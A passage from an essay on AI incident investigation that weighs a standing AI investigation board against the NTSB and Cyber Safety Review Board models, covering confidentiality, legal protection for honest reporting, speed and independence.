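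Investigators using CAST at OpenAI would have asked why the isolation between agents failed, why nobody noticed the attack, and why managers thought it was safe to restart the experiments in July. METR's remit excluded most of these questions.

### Should there be an AI investigation board?

A standing board with legal powers could investigate incidents without an invitation. METR has proposed a milder plan, in which AI companies would log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. A permanent staff could compare them and notice if several companies were making the same mistake. New state laws will produce more such reports, which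 will still need to be investigated.

One objection is that AI is too varied for a single board. The NTSB can already investigate a driverless car, as it did after the Uber crash, and an expert on chatbots would add little to an inquiry into a faulty heart monitor. This is a good reason to leave cars and medical devices to the existing bodies and give those bodies AI specialists. But general-purpose models have no equivalent of the NTSB, so this approach would not cover them.

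Companies also worry about trade secrets, but the NTSB already handles confidential designs. A detailed account of a cyberattack could help the next attacker, but a board could publish the causes without the method. Protecting companies that report honestly is harder. If prosecutors and plaintiffs could use everything a company told the board, its lawyers would advise it to say as little as possible. In aviation, the law keeps the NTSB's conclusions out of civil lawsuits but leaves the underlying facts available to the courts.

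Speed matters more in investigating AI incidents than aircraft accidents, because a model may be obsolete within months. The NTSB took 20 months to finish its report on the Uber crash, whereas METR published its findings about six weeks after the events it studied. An investigation board could publish a factual account within weeks and its full analysis later. For this, it would need the power to order a company on the first day to preserve its logs and models.

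The United States set up a similar body for cybersecurity, the Cyber Safety Review Board, in 2022. The board could not compel companies to give evidence, and some of its members worked in the industry, but it still produced a harsh report on Microsoft in 2024. The government dismissed its members in January 2025 while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks. An AI board would therefore need its independence written into law and a budget that the department it might criticise could not cut.

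A board that waits for a dramatic event would miss a failure like Robodebt. It would need other grounds for opening an inquiry, such as a high rate of successful appeals or repeated tribunal rulings against the same method.
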